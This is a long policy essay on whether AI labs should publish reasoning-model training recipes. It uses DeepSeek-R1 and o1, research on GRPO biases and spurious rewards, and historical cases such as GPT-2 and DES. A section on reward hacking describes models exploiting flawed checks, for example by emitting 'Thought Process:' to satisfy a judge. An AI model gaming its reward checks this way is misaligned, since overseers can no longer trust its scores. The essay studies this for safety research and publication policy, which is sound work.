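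The recipe is relevant to a misuser who wants an ability that no downloadable model has. Breaking into computer systems can suit reinforcement learning with automatic checks, since each attempt either gains access or doesn't. A skilled hacking group, especially a state-backed one, might therefore use the recipe to make an open model better at intrusion. The method is less suitable for fraud or propaganda because no quick automatic test can show whether a message would fool its victim.

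It would be hard for an outsider to tell whether a misuser had relied on R1's weights or on the published recipe. A criminal service built on a lightly modified copy of R1 would show that the weights had helped. To show that the recipe had helped, an investigator would need evidence of the training, such as a base model not distilled from R1, a set of automatically checked tasks, or logs from a reinforcement learning run. A count of harmful uses of R1 doesn't measure how much the paper helped, so it isn't a sound basis for predicting misuse when a laboratory releases only a paper.

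Careless users might cause harm as well as deliberate misusers, and Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that a similar analysis could cover careless use. With a training recipe, a careless user could be a start-up that copies the reinforcement learning, skips the safety training and sells the result. Such a company would be much more likely than a petty criminal to have the chips and engineers it needs.

### What a second recipe would have added

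Suppose OpenAI had published o1's full recipe in mid-2025, when R1's paper and the first replications were already available. Each group's gain would have depended on what was missing from the paper and replications.

Leading laboratories would have gained little from the basic method. The earlier estimate that late code saves them at most a month seems reasonable for anything they had already built their own way. Anything OpenAI disclosed about much larger runs might have helped them more.

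Well-funded followers stood to gain most. They had engineers and chips, but R1's paper left open several problems that money alone would not solve quickly. R1 could not use tools such as search engines. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. It also had no reliable reward for tasks like writing. If OpenAI's recipe contained good answers to any of these problems, a company like Xiaomi or StepFun could have used them within months. A laboratory that thinks it is safe to publish because "everyone has R1" would be overlooking these companies.

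Academic groups would have found many of the ordinary settings redundant by the time DeepSeek added them to its paper, because others had already published some of the same lessons. For example, DeepSeek reported that PPO, the older algorithm that uses a critic, did much worse than GRPO when a setting called λ was left at 0.95, a common default. λ affects how credit for a final answer reaches the earlier parts of an attempt, and raising it to 1 closed most of the gap. But the survey from 2025 already describes a project, VC-PPO, that had traced poor results on long chains of thought to the same setting and changed it to 1 for the critic. ByteDance's DAPO team had also found that loosening GRPO's upper limit on changes in probability helped, before DeepSeek disclosed how loose its own limit was.

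Good problems would have been more useful to academics than more training settings. Zhang and colleagues found that most open data sets covered mathematics and programming, with much less on science, logic puzzles and open-ended questions. A university group could have used a few thousand well-checked problems in those areas on a small model straight away. Such a group would have had little immediate use for OpenAI's advice on running thousands of chips.

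Low-skill misusers would have gained almost nothing directly, since they could use neither the recipe nor the problems. They might still have gained through the followers. If OpenAI's paper had helped a company finish a stronger model three months earlier, and that company had released the weights, misusers would also have had it three months earlier. To estimate this effect, OpenAI would have needed to know which followers could use its recipe and which of them usually release their weights.

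## What outside researchers learn from a published recipe

Even after every large competitor has the method, scientists can use a published recipe to check the developer's claims, find mistakes, avoid repeating finished work, and study how the training goes wrong. Lewis Tunstall, who refereed the R1 paper, told Scientific American that without a norm of sharing much of the process, it becomes "very hard to evaluate" whether such systems pose risks.

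Publication can also help the people whose work a developer used. In 2021 Tim Dettmers, now a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, published a way to train and run AI models on less powerful hardware. Mint reported shortly after R1's release that he had never been in contact with DeepSeek but had found his paper cited in its reports. Dettmers said the best part was that DeepSeek had described in detail how it used his idea, so he and others could now build on DeepSeek's version. His method concerns hardware, so this is an example of DeepSeek's general openness more than of R1's reinforcement learning. Better evidence about the reinforcement learning comes from researchers who ran the training themselves.

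### A flaw in GRPO

R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason more deeply. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another possible cause in GRPO itself. The algorithm divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so each token in attempt i has a weight of

Aᵢ / Lᵢ

where Aᵢ is the attempt's advantage and Lᵢ is its number of tokens.

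Suppose two wrong attempts both have an advantage of −1, and one is 500 tokens long and the other 5,000. Each token of the short attempt gets a penalty of 0.002, and each token of the long one only 0.0002. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. But among right answers, it reinforces short ones more strongly.

Liu and colleagues found a second bias. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. The division doubles every advantage when half of 16 attempts are right, but multiplies each one by about four when only one attempt is right.

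Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, leaves out both divisions. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics with each algorithm. Answers grew longer at first with both, but only GRPO kept lengthening them after the reward began to level off. On five benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO, with no loss of accuracy.

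The team also ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained to make R1-Zero, on 500 mathematics problems. The base model already wrote words like "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning, so the training didn't create this kind of reflection.

Later work supports the existence of the length bias more clearly than its importance. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same bias from a separate analysis. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its experiments with the corrected algorithm and found the same trends. In 2026, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* reported that a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO's way of averaging still gave much longer wrong answers than right ones. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has only a minor effect on GRPO, because right and wrong attempts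 roughly balance, and that it matters more in a later algorithm, GSPO. The bias therefore probably explains only part of why R1-Zero's answers grew.

### Whether the training adds new abilities

A model may score higher after reinforcement learning because it can solve new problems, or because it more reliably solves those it could already solve occasionally. To tell these apart, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. If a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a problem, its expected score on that problem is 1% on pass@1 and 92% on pass@256 (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶).

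The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of the training set.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's chance of a right answer on one attempt, but the share of problems it could solve at all shrank. The same pattern appeared in programming and in problems with images. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

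With so many attempts, some right answers could be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the AIME problems that the models rarely solved. The base model produced at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. Distillation gave a different result. A model trained on R1's outputs solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

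Some researchers dispute that the base model sets the limit. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, trained a Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic and reported that correct rewards took it past the base model's ceiling. They appear to define that ceiling as success within 16 attempts, which is much easier to beat than success within 256. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the base model if it follows a planned sequence of problems, or curriculum.

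The runs were also small. The one in the table trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 450 steps, whereas DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter R1-Zero for more than 8,000. Yue and colleagues' result is good evidence about the training most outsiders can afford, but weaker evidence about training at leading laboratories.

### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025), a team led by Rulin Shao of the University of Washington trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward check with worse and worse substitutes. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

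| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from real rewards. But the false rewards mostly failed on Llama and OLMo models, which other organizations had trained. They also did little for Qwen on the 2025 AIME, changing its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Those problems were written after the models' training data was collected.

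In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a probability. With this limit, ε, set to 0.2, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards can therefore strengthen habits the model already has. One useful habit of Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning in Python code, even though it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training with false rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to over 90%.

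Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized the MATH-500 test. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, both rates were zero. On new arithmetic problems, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also proposes that false rewards make the model retrieve stored answers.

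Memorization can't easily explain some later results. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, and calculated that the clipping limit provides no useful learning signal by itself. In October 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies* described an experiment in which a partly trained OLMo-2 model received strings of random tokens in place of questions, and coin tosses determined its rewards. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, as long as the prompt still included the instruction to solve a math problem. This partly reverses the original finding that the effect was mostly confined to Qwen.

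Some of the gain may not have come from better reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who rechecked several reinforcement learning papers, argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model with better prompting. Liu and colleagues had already found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% on MATH-500 without further training when given only the question. Training with random rewards brought the model to 70.8%, so it may mainly have undone the harm from an unsuitable prompt.

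The dispute is still open, and the explanations could all be partly right. But a Qwen model's gain on an old benchmark is poor evidence that a method works, so DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's own runs are better evidence for R1's recipe than the many replications that started from Qwen.

### Reward hacking under controlled conditions

Safety researchers can use open training recipes to plant a flaw in the reward and see whether the model learns to exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checks. In one, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a check that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct check. When the check instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When exploiting a flaw was rewarded only half the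 time, the model didn't learn to do it.

Random errors do much less damage. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and their Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. A developer who measures only how often a check is wrong could therefore overlook a rare error that is worse than a common one because the model can reliably trigger it.

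Models also learn to exploit flaws that nobody planted. Zhao and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and by the end of training, 94% of the outputs were the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. In a similar experiment by Li and colleagues, 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A researcher who could see only one of these 10 finished models would have had an even chance of missing the problem.

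Open models also help researchers examine the quality of the visible reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's answers weren't necessarily more accurate when they contained self-reflection, so a "wait" in the text is weak evidence that the model made a useful check. Yue and colleagues studied a model trained with a reward that checked only the final answer, and found that it had no sound solution for two of the six hard AIME problems it had answered correctly. These studies test whether the reasoning is correct. It is harder to establish whether the text faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer.

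### What a closed service would have allowed

Few of these experiments were possible for someone who could only send questions to o1.

| Experiment | What researchers needed | What they could have done through a closed service |
|---|---|---|
| Length bias | The formula, and code for training with and without the flaw | Count the tokens in the answers, without learning why there were so many |
| pass@k | The same model before and after training | Test the finished model only |
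| False rewards | Control of the reward, and base models from several developers | Very little, unless the seller let customers write their own rewards |
| Planted flaws | Control of the reward, and a record of the model's behavior during training | The same |

Outsiders could use R1's weights to study its answers, but they needed a working training method to vary the reward and see what changed.

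DeepSeek deserves only part of the credit for this research. Gupta and Joshi trace the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert and colleagues published in 2024, before R1. Some of the work on false rewards and faulty checks could have grown out of that recipe instead. But R1's results gave researchers a reason to do that work sooner, and the study of reflection in R1-Zero required DeepSeek's own models.

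### What a second recipe adds

If OpenAI published o1's recipe now, the choice of algorithm would probably be among the less informative parts. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and ByteDance's DAPO, under the same conditions. On the held-out problems, pass@1 ranged from 23.8% to 28.1% and pass@256 from 67.0% to 69.7%. Researchers would have learned little from a seventh algorithm at this scale, though differences might be larger in longer runs.

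Independent confirmation would be stronger evidence than the existing replications. Many of them share a base model, and Zhang and colleagues found that their data sets often draw on the same sources, such as the NuminaMath collection. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some quirk makes a replication misleading. The chance that five replications all mislead would be 0.03% if their quirks were independent, but 20% if they all inherited the same quirk from one base model. OpenAI has its own base models and data, so a similar result from OpenAI would rule out many shared causes.

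Shared code has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues checked five popular open programs for PPO and found the length bias in all of them, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried over a habit from ordinary language-model training. Reusing code saved each team some work but also spread the mistake. A laboratory that wrote its own training code might have avoided the error, and a comparison would then have exposed it.

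Large-scale results are the hardest for outsiders to produce themselves. Whether reinforcement learning eventually takes a model beyond what its base model can do is still disputed, partly because the people testing it can't afford long runs on large models. OpenAI could help settle this by reporting pass@256 for o1 and its base model, without publishing its training settings. So some of the scientific value of a second disclosure doesn't depend on releasing a recipe.

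A second account of failures, from OpenAI, would show which of DeepSeek's failures came from the methods themselves rather than from how DeepSeek applied them. Other teams would have better reason to avoid tree search if OpenAI had also failed with it, and would know that DeepSeek had missed something if OpenAI had succeeded. Outsiders have already done some of this work for process reward models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues in which training a small model against a process reward model cut its score on grade-school mathematics from 71% to 31%. OpenAI's experience would add less on process reward models than on failures that appear only in very large training runs.

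### Whether the same findings improve capabilities

The obvious objection is that all this research also helps people build stronger models. Liu and colleagues used their corrected algorithm to train a 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight chips. It scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, which they called a new record. Yue and colleagues show other developers where current reinforcement learning methods fall short, and end by calling for better ones. The work on reward hacking also has commercial uses, because developers have to fix failures such as a model answering every question with "Thought Process:" before they can sell it.

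Dettmers's example also supports both openness and secrecy. He was pleased at the prospect of building an even better model, and he also told Mint that DeepSeek had made it possible for far more organizations and countries to build leading ones. Anjney Midha, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, gave an older example. He said Google researchers published a paper concluding that massive language models probably weren't the way to go, and that OpenAI's engineers read it, came to the opposite conclusion and built GPT-3. Midha was arguing for openness, but Google could reasonably take the story as a reason to keep its research secret.

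A few of the findings mainly improve understanding. Wu and colleagues' test for memorized problems makes Qwen's scores less impressive but doesn't make any model stronger, and rechecking baselines has a similar effect. Even these findings help developers indirectly, because a team that knows which gains are false will stop spending money on them.

So the evidence doesn't separate safety findings from capability findings, and a laboratory can't justify publication by counting only the safety findings. The evidence gives some support to separating small-scale methods from the details of large-scale training. Nearly all the experiments described here used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, a public algorithm and simple rewards. The main exception, the work on DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero, required the weights of very large models but no knowledge of how to run large-scale training. None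 of these studies needed the engineering and settings that a well-funded follower would want most, though some questions about reward hacking may only arise in large-scale runs.

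## Earlier releases after others had caught up

Late disclosure predates reasoning models, and four earlier cases are documented well enough to compare. Two of them involved artifacts that people could use immediately. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 language model in 2019, and Google DeepMind released the code and weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, in 2024.

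The other two cases involved ideas. In 1994 an IBM researcher explained how his team had designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government adopted in 1977. In 1997 the British intelligence agency GCHQ revealed that its staff had invented public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a key.

| Case | What the holder kept back | Who caught up in public | Release | Total delay | Delay after others caught up |
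|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The larger models, training code and data | Two Brown University students, August 2019 | November 2019 | 9 months | 2 to 3 months |
| AlphaFold 3 | Code and weights | Several developers, August to November 2024 | November 2024 | 6 months | 3 months at most |
| DES | The design criteria, and the attack they guarded against | Academic cryptographers, 1990 | May 1994 | About 20 years | About 4 years |
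| Public-key cryptography | The idea and two working methods | Academic cryptographers, 1976 and 1977 | December 1997 | 23 to 27 years | About 20 years |

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released a paper and the smallest of its four versions. It withheld the larger models, the training code and the training text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cites possible misuse as the reason, such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. The company knew that some researchers could reproduce and release the model themselves, but it hoped to limit how many groups could do so at first and gain time to discuss publication rules.

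OpenAI then released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full 1.5-billion version on 5 November, a date confirmed by The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019). In the meantime, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave four research organizations access to the larger models.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had released a model of the largest size. Two master's students at Brown University released one later that month. According to *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, the two had no previous experience with language models. The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and changed few of its settings. OpenAI had said little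 about how it cleaned its training text, so they built their own version of the text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

Training the copy would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google provided the computing. On most test sets, the copy predicted text about as well as the original. The students put its weights online, along with a notebook that anyone could use to generate text.

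Another student, Connor Leahy of the Technical University of Munich, had intended to publish his own replica but changed his mind after talking with other researchers, according to OpenAI's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). His decision made no lasting difference, because the Brown students released theirs.

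OpenAI also had trouble finding out how close others were to replicating its work. Solaiman and colleagues write that they were "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts", since researchers usually keep unpublished work private. A laboratory today would probably find it even harder, because much more money now depends on the answer.

The students' success doesn't appear to have decided the timing of the full release. OpenAI wrote in November that others had released larger language models since August, but that it had kept to its original plan to give the field a complete example of a staged release. It also cited a survey by Cornell University researchers in which people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the full model seemed only slightly more dangerous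 than the 774-million-parameter model, which was already public.

The November release probably changed very little for anyone who wanted to misuse GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues thought that staged release would mainly affect people with low or middling skills and resources, because states and sophisticated criminals could build their own models. The Brown copy had already given those less capable people a model they could use without the skills or the $50,000 needed to train one.

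Researchers gained somewhat more, since OpenAI released the full model partly to help people detect its output and published a detector that recognized about 95% of the model's text. The company had estimated in August that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use, so this one was useful for research but not yet as a defense. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the detector would also help people evade it.

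There is less evidence about what happened afterwards. OpenAI's statement that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse covers only the months before the full release, and it relied on monitoring public forums, where a state or an organized criminal group is unlikely to discuss its plans. One of OpenAI's partners, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for their cause, but this did not show that any had done so.

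Secrecy therefore kept a full-size model from the public for about six months, and the last two or three months of the schedule protected little. Other developers have had less time. Stability AI planned a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company began offering access online, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

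### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024. Scientists could submit molecules to a web server but could not download the code or weights. Human Progress, quoting a *Nature* news story, reports that the company initially saw this as balancing access for researchers with protecting its commercial interests. Isomorphic was using the model to develop drugs.

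Many scientists objected that they could not check the results. According to the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, ten of them said in a letter to *Nature*'s editors that the amount of disclosure was "appropriate for an announcement on a company website". More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by 28 May. DeepMind quickly promised to release a downloadable version for academic use within six months.

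Meanwhile, other developers were rebuilding the model from the published description. HelixFold3 came out in August, Chai-1 by October, and Protenix and Boltz in November. DeepMind had made its promise before any of them appeared, so it was responding to its critics rather than to competitors who had caught up. Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* dates the release to 11 November and says only that it was meant to help advance research.

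Anyone could download AlphaFold 3's code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, and they had to ask. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* reports that the terms also reserved the model's output for non-commercial organizations. By contrast, Boltz's license let companies use and modify both its code and its weights.

Academics could now run the original model and test the paper's claims. They couldn't have done this with a reimplementation, because poor results might only mean that the copy was poor. Some academics could have used HelixFold3 or Boltz for their research instead, so the value of the release to them depends on how accurate those copies were. Several groups released a similar model, but that doesn't establish that any of them matched the original.

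Drug companies gained much less, although they had obvious uses for the model. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that five of them teamed up in October 2025 to train OpenFold3, another reimplementation, on their own confidential data. Almost a year after DeepMind's release, they still thought an alternative was worth paying to train further. For these companies, the license limited the release's impact more than the fact that competitors had already caught up.

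### The DES design criteria

The government published the whole DES cipher, and anyone could build a machine that used it, but IBM kept its reasons for the design secret. One was to resist a powerful attack that outside cryptographers did not yet know about.

DES uses a secret key to scramble 64-bit blocks in 16 rounds. In each round, it looks up parts of the message in eight tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. Outsiders could see the numbers in the tables but didn't know how IBM had chosen them. Many suspected a "trap door", a hidden weakness that would let anyone who knew about it read the messages.

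The attack is called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages, a and b, that differ in a known way. The cipher mixes part of the key, k, into both by an operation called exclusive or, written ⊕, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. The key then drops out of the comparison:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The attacker therefore knows the difference entering an S-box without knowing the key. Some input differences make certain output differences more likely, so the attacker can predict a probable pattern of differences through all the rounds. When a pair of encrypted messages fits the pattern, the attacker can work out part of the key.

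IBM's team chose the tables to make every such pattern unlikely. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gives the calculation for the pattern that most favors an attacker. It involves three S-boxes in every second round, and the difference passes through them as predicted with a probability of

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192

or about 1 in 234. An attacker can skip some of the first and last rounds, but the pattern still has to hold for 12 rounds, which means passing through the S-boxes six times. The chance of that is (35/8192)⁶, or about 1 in 160 trillion. This agrees with the estimate of Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the academics who developed the attack independently, that breaking DES would take about 160 trillion chosen messages. In practice nobody could get a target to encrypt that many.

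IBM kept its design criteria for the Data Encryption Standard (DES) secret after discussions with the US National Security Agency. Anyone who read them could have deduced differential cryptanalysis, an attack that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost some of its lead in cryptography. Coppersmith writes that the IBM team knew of the attack as early as 1974. Biham and Shamir began investigating it in 1988, another academic published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir soon published several papers on it.

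Coppersmith published the criteria in May 1994, partly to dispel the rumors of a trap door. By then, little in his paper was new. Outside cryptographers had worked out several of the criteria in 1976 by studying the tables. The old encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* says Biham and Shamir's work had also eased some of the suspicion by showing that the S-boxes resisted their attack far better than random ones would have. Coppersmith had helped design DES and admitted to strong opinions about its history, but readers could check his criteria against the published tables.

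Coppersmith's paper did contain some useful advice. It recommended that future ciphers use a stricter criterion, larger S-boxes or more rounds to resist linear cryptanalysis, a newer attack that needed less text than differential cryptanalysis. But as far as he could remember, the stricter criterion had not been among the original ones, so this advice was new and would have been just as useful if IBM had never kept anything secret.

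Publishing the same criteria in 1977 would have had a large effect. Cryptographers in other countries were designing ciphers without knowing about the attack, and academics later used it or its early forms against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Publication would have helped NTT build a stronger cipher and also helped anyone trying to break the ciphers already in use.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

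In an internal report that O'Reilly dates to 1970, GCHQ mathematician James Ellis showed that public-key cryptography was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks described what was essentially the RSA method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson came up with a method very similar to Diffie-Hellman key exchange in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea independently in 1976, and the academics who gave RSA its name developed their version the following year.

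GCHQ said nothing officially until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's account of Diffie's career. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998) dates the release of the first document to 1 December, a few days after Ellis died. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* lists it as one of six papers written between 1970 and 1987.

By this time cryptographers had been working with both methods for two decades. Schneier, a cryptographer, reported that experts accepted GCHQ's claims, but he called them "an interesting footnote" and expected that nobody would rename the methods. Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel. The release gave Ellis, Cocks and Williamson some of the credit they were due, but it didn't enable anyone to build anything they couldn't have built before. Schneier gave no reason for the timing.

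Schneier argues that GCHQ never understood the value of the work it originally decided to keep secret. An army can distribute keys through its chain of command, so GCHQ's cryptographers saw little need for strangers to be able to communicate secretly. They also didn't think of digital signatures, which let anyone verify who sent a message. If GCHQ had published Cocks's report in 1973, academics would have had a working method about four years sooner, and some would probably have seen uses that GCHQ had missed. The holder of a secret can therefore badly underestimate the benefits of publishing it.

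### How far the cases support the argument

The DES and GCHQ releases come closest to having no impact, because equivalent ideas had been public for years. They support the claim that publishing a method changes little once the public has an equivalent. But they provide almost no evidence about the more common situation in which a few rivals have caught up privately. During the 1970s and 1980s, both IBM and the National Security Agency knew about differential cryptanalysis, and publishing it would still have changed a great deal for everyone else.

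GPT-2 supports the claim for misuse, but only from late August 2019, when the Brown students released an equivalent model to the public. Earlier that month, several groups had replicated GPT-2, but no full-size copy was public. If OpenAI had released everything then because others had replicated the model, it would have given the full model to spammers who could not use the private copies.

AlphaFold 3 doesn't support the claim well. Similar models were available by the time of the release, but academics could now test the original, while the license left companies dependent on the alternatives. An artifact can be valuable even when the idea behind it is public, because recipients don't have to rebuild it or wonder whether they rebuilt it correctly.

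None of the four holders is on record as releasing its work mainly because others had caught up. OpenAI was following a schedule, DeepMind was answering its critics, Coppersmith wanted to clear up a suspicion, and GCHQ's motive is unclear. The cases are therefore evidence about the effects of late releases, but not about how well organizations that publish for this reason judge whether others have caught up.

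The sample is also biased because it includes only secrets that have come out. A similar comparison made in 1996 would have missed GCHQ's work, which was still secret. Methods that are still secret today may include some that rivals have never matched, or some that would be harmful to publish even now.

Because DeepSeek-R1's method is already public, publishing o1's basic algorithm now would be more like publishing Coppersmith's criteria. Publishing OpenAI's training problems and code would be more like releasing AlphaFold 3's weights.

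## Deciding what to publish, in how much detail, and when

A laboratory that has kept a method secret can release part of it and withhold the rest. For example, OpenAI could publish o1's algorithm without the training problems, or describe the method now and release the code a year later. A laboratory can't take back what it has published, so it should first work out what each kind of release would reveal.

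### From a confirmation to a finished model

The table starts with the release that leaves outsiders the most work to do.

| Release | Who gains most | What the laboratory still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation that a known method works | Teams choosing between several candidate methods | All the details |
| A sketch of the main steps | Well-funded followers, who can find the settings by experiment | Settings, data and failed attempts |
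| The full recipe | Well-funded followers and capable academic groups | Its own code, data and weights |
| Training code | Academic groups and small companies | Future versions, and some commercial use through the license |
| Training data | Academic groups and others who train small models | Future versions, and some commercial use through the license |
| Weights | Anyone who can run the model, including misusers | Some commercial use through the license |

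The laboratory can't undo any of these releases. It can delete a file from its website, but other people will have copies. A license restricts companies that fear a lawsuit, as AlphaFold 3's did, but a criminal can ignore it.

Which material is riskiest to publish depends on what the laboratory is worried about. A laboratory worried about fraud should be most careful with the weights, while one worried about competitors may care more about the settings.

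Releasing in stages lets a laboratory learn more before it goes further. Suppose it thinks publishing its settings has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 30 units of harm. The expected value of publishing now is (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 30), or +2. If waiting six months would reduce the benefit by 3 units but let the laboratory learn which case is true, it could publish only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.8 × 7, or +5.6.

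Delaying publication is worthwhile only if the laboratory learns more about the risk in the meantime. A fixed embargo, like the six months reported at Google DeepMind, ends on schedule whether or not that happens.

### Sharing with a few people and registering the rest

A laboratory can also show a method to selected outsiders, or announce that it is withholding something and explain why. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) combines these options in a four-level ladder.

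| Level | What the researchers do |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Release the code, the evaluation method, the overall results and any data they legally can |
| L1, public with redactions | Remove prompts, weights or attack details that would add to capabilities, and record why |
| L2, controlled access | Share sensitive material with vetted outsiders under agreed terms |
| L3, delayed release | Announce now that the material exists and why they are withholding it, then release it once the risk falls or protections exist |

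Under Navaie's proposal, a committee decides on each restriction. It includes the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and usually an outside expert. The members record who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether partial release would be enough, which level applies, and when they will reconsider. Their names go in a public log, and anyone can challenge the decision before a second committee in which at least half the members are new.

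Navaie designed this for claims about safety, so it doesn't fully apply to training recipes that improve capability. The paper draws a comparison with drug companies, which publish their trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they synthesize the drug. By that standard, OpenAI should publish evidence about how its models behave but could keep the training method secret. The review date is probably the most useful part for recipes, because a laboratory that says nothing never has to reconsider. It is unclear whether companies would accept the rest. Navaie has tested the scoring rubric on eight papers, which is a much easier test than asking a company to let outsiders challenge what it keeps secret.

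OpenAI has begun a version of controlled access. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, the company announced that four outside organizations would assess its safety work: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessors can receive model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs.

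Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

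Assessors with this kind of access can settle specific questions, such as whether training rewarded a model for deceiving its monitors. The access is much less useful to a university group that wants to change the reward and study the effect. It is only partly reversible, because an assessor will still know the method after OpenAI ends their access.

### Who must agree at Conjecture

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets a stricter procedure. It defines an "infohazard" as information that could speed up work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The company assigns every project to one of three levels.

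- Secret: only people on a written list may know about it.
- Private: certain groups may know, such as the whole company or another safety organization.
- Public: anyone may know.

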